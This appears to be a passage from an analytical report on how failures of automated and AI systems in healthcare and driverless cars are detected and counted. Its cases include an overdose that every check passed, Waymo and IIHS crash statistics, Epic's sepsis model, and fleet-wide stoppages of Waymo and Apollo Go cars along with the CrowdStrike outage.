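Several safeguards then failed to stop the order. The software issued alerts, but the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed them, according to The Health Care Blog. Wachter told WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that physicians received 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month. If, for example, 35 out of 35,000 alerts concerned a real danger, someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss all 35. Adding alerts to catch more errors could make this worse.

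The order went next to a $7 million dispensing robot, which packed the 38½ tablets as a single dose. Nicholas Carr wrote on his blog Rough Type that a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong. The hospital had good reason to trust the robot. UCSF (2011) had announced that the new automated pharmacy prepared 350,000 doses without an error during its introduction, which supports an error rate below about one in 117,000 by the zero-failure formula. But the robot's job was to match the order, and it did so for Garcia too, so his overdose would have counted as a success by the same measure.

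The last check was a bar-code scan. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first tablet instead, and the computer confirmed that the order called for all of them, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets. He had a major seizure but recovered.

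The robot and the bar-code scanner both worked as designed, but they could only verify the tablets against the order, a specification that was itself wrong. Each successful check also made the people involved less suspicious, because it looked like further evidence that the dose was right. But the checks were not independent. Both relied on the order being correct, so a wrong order would pass both every time, and a third check of the same kind would not help.

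A program that blocked any order far above the usual maximum could have stopped this order even if nobody had foreseen the mix-up over units. Such limits are harder to set at a teaching hospital, because some patients with rare diseases or in research trials need unusual doses. Doctors would need a way to override the limit, and if they had to do so often, they would probably do it without much thought, as they did with the alerts.

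The case is a poor argument for returning to paper orders. The Incidental Economist stresses that automated ordering improves safety on average, even though it introduces new errors. A pharmacist filling a paper order would probably have questioned a dose of 38½ tablets, but might misread a doctor's handwriting on another day.

### What the reports about TruDi establish

Investigators know far less about injuries associated with newer devices that use machine learning. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning algorithm to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Even a small error can be dangerous because the sinuses are close to the brain and major arteries.

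In 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injury in roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events since. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to Prothom Alo's *অস্ত্রোপচারে এআই*, a Bengali version of the story. Most of the reports alleged that the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and in two others patients had strokes after damage to an artery.

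Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*, Tangermann quotes the allegation that the product was "arguably safer" before Acclarent added AI. Reuters could not verify the claims independently. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury. Several other outlets carried the story but relied on Reuters, so they do not confirm it independently.

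Integra is right about the reports. They may be incomplete, and the FDA does not collect them to determine causes, as Prothom Alo notes. Still, the yearly number of reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years to 100 in about four years. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity or the lawsuits may also have led people to report problems they would once have ignored. Acclarent may have changed other parts of the system too, so even a real increase in failures might not have come from the AI.

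To find out, an investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, logs showing whether the AI was running each time, and a comparison of the position on the screen with the instrument's true position, perhaps from scans taken during the operation. The reports are a good reason to investigate TruDi, but without such an inquiry, neither they nor Integra's denial can establish whether its AI injured anyone or whether it is safe.

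Evidence from use matters even more because the FDA can clear a device for sale without requiring trials on patients. To sell the Therac-25 in the United States, AECL had to show only that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to a product already on sale.

### An insulin pump that ran out of power

The cause is much clearer in a 2024 failure of automated insulin delivery. Tandem Diabetes Care, an American maker of insulin pumps, recalled a version of the iPhone app that communicates with its pump. According to the FDA's recall notice, the app could crash, and the phone would then restart it automatically. Repeated crashes and restarts increased Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery, and the pump could shut down earlier than its user expected. Without insulin, a person with diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours. The notice listed 224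 reported injuries and no deaths as of mid-April 2024.

Nothing in this account suggests an error in the program that calculated the insulin doses. Engineers could have tested it on every virtual patient in the Virginia and Padua simulator without finding the problem, because the simulator models glucose and insulin but not phones or batteries. Testing the phone and the pump together for several days might have revealed the problem if the app had crashed during the test.

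### Why illness hides the harm

Doctors can easily mistake harm from a medical device for the effects of a disease or its treatment, because the patient is usually already ill. A driving error such as passing a stopped school bus is easier to recognize, even when nobody is hurt. The first Therac-25 victim, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. Her cancer doctor at first attributed the redness to her disease or a normal reaction, and the hospital continued to treat her with the same machine. The Hamilton patient died of her cancer within four months, and her autopsy found that she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation had she lived.

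Harm can go unnoticed even when it affects many people. In 2009, Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles found that a misunderstanding about a CT scanner's default setting had exposed 206 patients to eight times the intended radiation. Scientific American's *Hospital error leads to CT scan radiation overdoses in 206 patients* reports that nobody noticed until a stroke patient told the hospital he was losing his hair. A smaller overdose might have caused no visible injury and gone undetected for much longer.

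If a device only makes a common complication more frequent, individual cases may not look suspicious. Suppose that 2% of patients have a complication after surgery and a faulty device raises this to 3%. A study would need about 3,800 patients with the device and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. One surgeon might never perform enough operations to notice. The fault would have caused a third of the complications in patients with the device, but there would be no way to tell which ones.

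### Who investigates a medical failure

The NTSB can examine a transport accident independently of the manufacturer and the regulator. For most device failures in the United States, the maker does the main investigation and reports to the FDA, so the result depends heavily on the maker's willingness to suspect its own product. After the first accident at Tyler, AECL told the physicist there that it knew of no overdoses by the machine, although it had already dealt with the Hamilton injury and received a lawsuit from Marietta.

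When the Therac-25 accidents began, only manufacturers and importers had to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Hospitals did not even have to tell the manufacturer. In 1989 the investigative arm of Congress testified that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required hospitals and similar institutions to report too, but reporting is still voluntary for individual doctors and patients. Even a hospital that wants to comply must first suspect the device, and the Yakima staff had been told they had no reason to.

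England has come closer to the transport model. Since October 2023, its statutory Health Services Safety Investigations Body has investigated patient safety without assigning blame. It covers health care in general, so devices are only part of its work. In July 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving its functions into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. The move would weaken the separation between investigator and regulator that the NTSB has. In the United States, members of Congress introduced bills in 2022 and 2024 to create a National Patient Safety Board, but neither became law.

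An independent board could have compared the Therac-25 burns in Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima before the first patient in Tyler was hurt, though it would not have made the machine's faults obvious, since AECL's own engineers struggled to reproduce them. Instead, the clinics learned about one another's accidents mostly through personal contacts. They formed a user group in 1986, and at its second meeting, in March 1987, physicists, regulators and AECL finally reviewed all six overdoses together.

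## What crash and recall counts show about systems in use

To work out how often a system fails in everyday use, researchers need to know how many times it failed and how much it was used. Waymo publishes both for its driverless cars. Its competitors publish little or nothing about their mileage, and outsiders rarely know how often doctors use a particular medical device.

### Waymo's own figures

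By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. Its rates of crashes that injured anyone and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were both 82% below the human benchmarks. These figures include crashes that other people caused.

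Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes over a distance in which average drivers would have had about 58. Chance can noticeably affect a count that small, but if the benchmark for average drivers is right, the true reduction is unlikely to be smaller than about 85%.

The benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven few miles, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile. It also corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police, in effect dividing the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

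Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with an ordinary car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers. Comparing it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles would make it seem twice as dangerous as they are.

The benchmark describes average driving, which includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the cars by comparing insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. Waymo also could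 not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The researchers found significantly fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmarks, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. Peer reviewers checked the method, but the company chose it. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so others can repeat the calculation.

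### What the insurers' institute found

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four metropolitan areas from 2021 to 2024.

The three researchers' main problem was that companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing. About half of all crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and including doubtful cases. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved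 a Waymo car with no human driver.

Those 64 crashes happened in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues coded as not worth reporting. Adding 16% of the 308 excluded driverless Waymo crashes would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. This adjustment is probably too harsh on Waymo, because police were absent from many of the crashes that the researchers did count.

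The results differ greatly between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two analyses use very different human benchmarks for that city.

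| Area | Human injury rate per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | The same, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the benchmarks are almost identical once both include unreported crashes, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars used, many of them in the dense city centre. Waymo's choice is more suitable in principle, but it affects the overall result because San Francisco accounts for over half of the injury crashes Waymo says human drivers would have had. With the lower benchmark for that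 city, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 71%, compared with 82% using its own.

Cruise's crash record is a reason not to treat Waymo's as evidence about driverless cars in general. In about 5 million miles without a safety driver, Cruise's cars had 41 crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered possibly reportable. That is roughly 8 crashes per million miles, about twice the human average in the study. This is only a rough estimate, because Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco and its mileage figure is approximate.

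### What the record shows about deaths

RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to that distance, but at least two people had died in crashes involving its cars by June 2026. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed him.

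With two deaths, the test would require about 578 million miles, so Waymo has not passed it, but this does not mean that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers. RAND counts each death once in its human rate, however many vehicles were involved. To compare that rate with deaths in crashes involving a Waymo, we need to know how often an ordinary vehicle is involved in a fatal crash.

Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 such involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's true rate were the same, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths, but it includes any fatal crashes among the roughly three it classes as serious. If all three were fatal, the chance of three or fewer would be about 15%. This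 evidence suggests, but does not establish, that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Another death occurred in August 2026, after the June cut-off. A car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

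In all three crashes, another driver or rider seems to have started the chain of events. Counting them is fair, because the human figures also include drivers who didn't cause their crashes. But the three crashes reveal little about how often Waymo's own mistakes cause deaths. Even if its software had caused no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the zero-failure formula would rule out only death rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the total American rate RAND used.

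### Whether driverless cars crash differently

The reduction in Waymo's injury crashes varies a lot by crash type. The table compares Waymo's count with the number the company expects from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
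| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes have fallen least, so they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of human drivers'. Teoh and colleagues found little evidence that this is because robotaxis brake unexpectedly and other drivers hit them. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human drivers' cars, although the sample was too small to rule out equal rates. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did.

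*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, preprint, November 2026) compares the mix of crash types in 828 automated-vehicle incidents from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company. It can show which crash types make up a larger or smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes, but not whether those vehicles crash more or less often.

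Two types of crash made up a consistently smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes. The share of turn-across-path crashes, typically left turns in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which incidents Jang counted. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle struck another vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. Human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often, since each such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

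Jang worked alone and used a language model to classify the crashes from the companies' descriptions. The model's crash type matched NHTSA's other data in 74% of the cases that Jang could check. These errors matter little for the single-vehicle result, because the model tended to report too many such crashes and correcting for that makes the difference larger. The turn-across-path result is less certain, because nobody could check the model's accuracy on that type and an upper limit calculated without the model did not always confirm the difference. The limit rose above the human share when Jang adjusted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

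The model also missed most crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other one, identifying only 7 of the 26 shown by the recorded damage. Jang attributes this to the wording of the operators' crash descriptions, which the model followed despite instructions to consider only how the vehicles touched. The rear-end result therefore uses the recorded damage instead. Human readers such as Teoh and colleagues depend on the same descriptions, and the wording may influence them too.

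Driverless crashes also injure people less often, partly because many of the vehicles are empty. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. About half of the driverless vehicles had no one inside, and 44% of the crashes involving those with passengers caused an injury. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the gap. That part of the gap benefits public safety but is not evidence of better driving. Waymo points out that its crashes with an airbag deployment, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes.

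The standard crash types are poorly suited to finding new kinds of failure because researchers developed them from crashes between human drivers. In San Francisco, a Cruise car lost track of a woman underneath it and dragged her along the street. That would count as a pedestrian crash, as would a car failing to brake for someone on a crossing. The finding that no type has increased therefore shows only that any new failures have been too rare or too mild to outweigh the crashes that automation prevented.

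### What a low crash rate can hide

Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not handle the difficult situations people face. This is right about common difficulties, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, which a large fleet meets regularly, but the argument is weak for rare ones. An undiscovered software fault that seriously injured someone once in 100 million miles would probably have caused two or three such crashes so far. Waymo would then have had about six serious crashes instead of three, still some 90% below the benchmark.

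A company-wide average can also hide a bad software update. Waymo combines all its releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. If a release made serious crashes ten times as frequent and was used for 20 million miles before Waymo replaced it, it would cause about two serious crashes on average, with an 11% chance of none. Either result would look normal. Serious crashes are now so rare in Waymo's fleet that counting them is a slow way to detect a problem.

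Many failures don't cause crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus violations, so even perfect crash data would have shown no sign of them. Crash data would also miss a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when the car stops suddenly and two others collide while avoiding it. This exclusion is fair because police records leave out human drivers in the same position, but it means the comparison misses one way a strange driving style could hurt people. The figures also cover only surface streets, so they exclude the freeways where Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones.

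News reports do not fill these gaps, because journalists cover the dramatic cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a database of AI incidents, built mostly from media coverage, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles. From 2019 to early 2025, the correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in step. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while the state received at least one report every month.

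Counts can be misleading without mileage, even when they are complete. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the number per mile appeared to fall, though not significantly. A growing fleet can have more crashes every year even as each car becomes safer. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA collect monthly mileage for each location, and record whether a car was driving itself or under remote control just before the impact. NHTSA designed its reporting system mainly to find defects, and a single report can be enough to find one, but comparing the safety of companies requires more data.

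### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

Medicine has no equivalent of mileage, so researchers often count recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance.

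That last figure suggests that testing before sale missed problems that ordinary use soon exposed. But it is probably also partly due to how new the devices are. Suppose a device is equally likely to be recalled in each of its first five years. Over the full five years, a fifth of recalls should come in the first. But if half of the devices in a study are five years old and the other half only one, a third of the recalls will fall in the first year, because the newer devices have not had time for later ones. For the same reason, the share of these devices that have had a recall will probably rise above 6% as they age.

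Lee and colleagues also found that many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, a test of how well a device works on patients' data that the FDA often does not require. Better testing would presumably catch some errors earlier, but the association between missing validation and recalls does not prove this alone. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may test less thoroughly, or they may sell more devices to more hospitals, giving users more chances to notice a fault. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often each device was used.

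A recall also requires somebody to recognise the problem and report it. The recall may concern a cable or a battery rather than the AI, and a careful company may recall a device for a fault that a careless one ignores. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the FDA's reports of device failures and injuries and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective. The 890 devices without a recall may include many good ones, some that hardly anyone uses and some whose errors nobody has noticed.

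### The sepsis model that missed most cases

A failure can stay out of such records altogether, as happened with a program for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, so early treatment matters. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff.

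Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It would still have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts concerned a patient with sepsis. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its own documents.

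Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do, and that may account for some of the difference. But the study used the model as many hospitals received it, and those hospitals could not easily have known how badly it performed.

A count of failures would not have revealed this. When the model missed a patient, nothing broke and no alarm sounded, and the patient then developed an illness that is common in hospitals anyway. The researchers found the problem only because they looked at every stay, including those in which the model gave no alert. Few hospitals have the staff to review every stay for each program they buy.

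*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) counted only the scores that the model produced before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. At that early stage, the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The model seems to have learned partly from doctors' own actions, such as ordering tests. Like the X-ray networks that recognised the hospital instead of the disease, it could do better on an ordinary test than in the situation where people needed it.

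The pandemic then changed the patient population. At 24 American hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the weeks after the first COVID-19 cases arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The same program was producing far more alerts per patient at many hospitals at once, when staff had the least time to check them.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. It relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics and used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about another, because the two are no longer running quite the same model.

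## Whether such failures should be treated as catastrophic in critical infrastructure

Crash counts average a fleet's failures over millions of miles, so they reveal little about a day on which every vehicle fails at once. That possibility matters most in critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, transport and hospital care that a society cannot go without for long. The argument for treating unforeseen failures there as catastrophic has four steps:

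1. Engineers cannot list unforeseen failures in advance, so they cannot estimate how likely each one is.
2. Vehicles or hospitals that run identical software share its faults, so one failure can reach all of them together.
3. Infrastructure services depend closely on each other, and the people who once ran them by hand move on or lose their skills, so a failure spreads and nobody can take over.
4. The risk therefore belongs in the highest severity class until someone shows a limit to the harm.

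In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield pointed out that safety certification assumes a system that never changes, so a system that keeps learning invalidates its own certificate. He wanted slower development and a ban on driverless cars without certified software. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by the security researcher Dan Geer and six colleagues, warned that dependence on identical software from Microsoft exposed most of the world's computers to the same attacks. After a blackout stalled Waymo's cars in 2025, Philip Koopman, who works on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that fleets can cope with an earthquake.

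### Three failures a day, or three thousand at once

Suppose a company runs 3,000 robotaxis and each one breaks down on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, about three break down on an average day, and more than ten break down on the same day about once every nine years. If one shared fault causes all the breakdowns, the average is still three a day, but no cars break down on 999 days out of 1,000 and all 3,000 break down on the remaining day.

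The harm can vary greatly, though, with the number of cars that need towing. If tow crews can clear 20 cars an hour, they need nine minutes for three cars and more than six days for 3,000.

Real fleets fall between these extremes. Reliability engineers describe the mixture with a "beta factor", the share of each unit's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. With a beta factor of 10%, the 3,000 cars have an average of 2.7 independent breakdowns a day, and the whole fleet stops on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The overall average is still three breakdowns a day. The company would have about a 90% chance of seeing no fleet-wide stop in three years, and could easily conclude from its records that its cars fail independently.

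A failure that is rare for one company happens more often across a society that depends on many such systems. If 100 separate systems each failed completely on one day in 10,000, one of them would fail about every 100 days.

### Perrow's normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the classic account of how small failures spread, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack for anyone to stop or improvise. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards do not necessarily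 help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Perrow would have abandoned nuclear power but thought modest improvements were enough for air traffic control, chemical plants, and roads and cars. Road traffic in 1984 was loosely coupled, since a driver who misread a junction had no effect on cars across town. Robotaxis that share software and a pool of remote assistants are more tightly coupled.

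A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations, which researchers call high-reliability organisations, run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. The group studied aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a moving deck. The crews train constantly and back each other up, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

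The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the high-reliability theory to do better but found a series of near misses, some caused by safeguards. In 1962 a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters. No weapon detonated by accident in the period he studied, so defenders of the high-reliability theory can also cite this history.

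Robotaxi companies and hospitals can copy useful practices from the Berkeley findings, but carrier crews had decades of experience with equipment that changed slowly. A company that replaces its driving software every few weeks has much less time to learn how each version fails.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. This procedure had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked and some cars had to wait for an answer.

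Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Such a team can cope well and then suddenly fall behind. Suppose all 70 are working and each request takes one minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 100 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute, and after half an hour a car that sends a new request has to wait about 13 minutes. It may block a junction the whole time, and the robotaxis stuck behind it may send requests too.

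*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stoppages with cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once.

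SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had started the blackout. The city's emergency managers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

This failure was only partly unforeseen. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes the road conditions as unusual but foreseeable. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants, and a federal advisory committee had recommended similar planning in late 2024. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company's system treats each car as independent.

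Waymo responded with an update that gives every car information about power cuts, so it can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also makes the whole fleet depend on the same outage information.

Cars stalled again after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks took hours to reach them because of the same traffic jam, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Any backup plan that relied on tow trucks therefore failed for the same reason as the cars.

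### Wuhan, March 2026

The cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, failed more uniformly. On the evening of 31 March 2026, they began stopping on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that police received the first calls at around 8:57 p.m. and later said everyone had got out safely. At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer in a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors still opened, but some passengers stayed inside because they were afraid of the heavy traffic, in some cases for nearly two hours.

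Police gave the preliminary cause only as a "system failure". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Ifeng, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made each car follow a "minimal risk strategy" and stop where it was. It also reports several rear-end collisions. This explanation for the stoppage is plausible, since a lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped together, but it is not an official finding.

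If this explanation is right, the cars followed a rule that is reasonable for one car with a broken link on a quiet street. On an elevated highway, the same rule endangers passengers, and when a hundred cars follow it at once, it also overwhelms the people meant to help. According to a later Ifeng report (2026), one passenger said the system repeatedly disconnected him when he pressed the emergency button, and customer service answered only after more than 20 calls.

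Chinese regulators reacted strongly to the Baidu outage, which caused no reported injuries. They stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported that permits gradually resumed in some cities after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. Apollo Go was back in parts of Wuhan by 3 August.

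### The CrowdStrike update

The largest recent common-cause failure involved security software, not an autonomous system. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American company whose software monitors computers for attacks, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled its non-urgent surgery, according to Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

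CrowdStrike later explained that the update contained a rule that compared 21 values, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it crashed Windows. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program had never needed to read it, and tests with those rules had passed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them one by one.

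The CrowdStrike outage disrupted digital services at at least 759 American hospitals, according to a study described in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The researchers classed 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services as patient-facing. They detected the disruptions remotely over the internet, so they could not tell whether patients were harmed. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not verified that the affected services ran its software.

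Hospitals kept working during the CrowdStrike outage. The American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser said they "rose to the occasion" (AHA, *CrowdStrike posts preliminary post incident report*, 2024). The association represents hospitals, so this praise is weak evidence, but staff could fall back on paper and postpone operations. Nurses who have never worked without electronic records would find using paper harder.

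Perrow's warning about safeguards fits all these cases. CrowdStrike's software was meant to protect computers, Waymo's cars requested confirmation as a precaution, and Baidu's cars apparently stopped because their designers considered stopping the safest response.

### A stopped car is not a disaster

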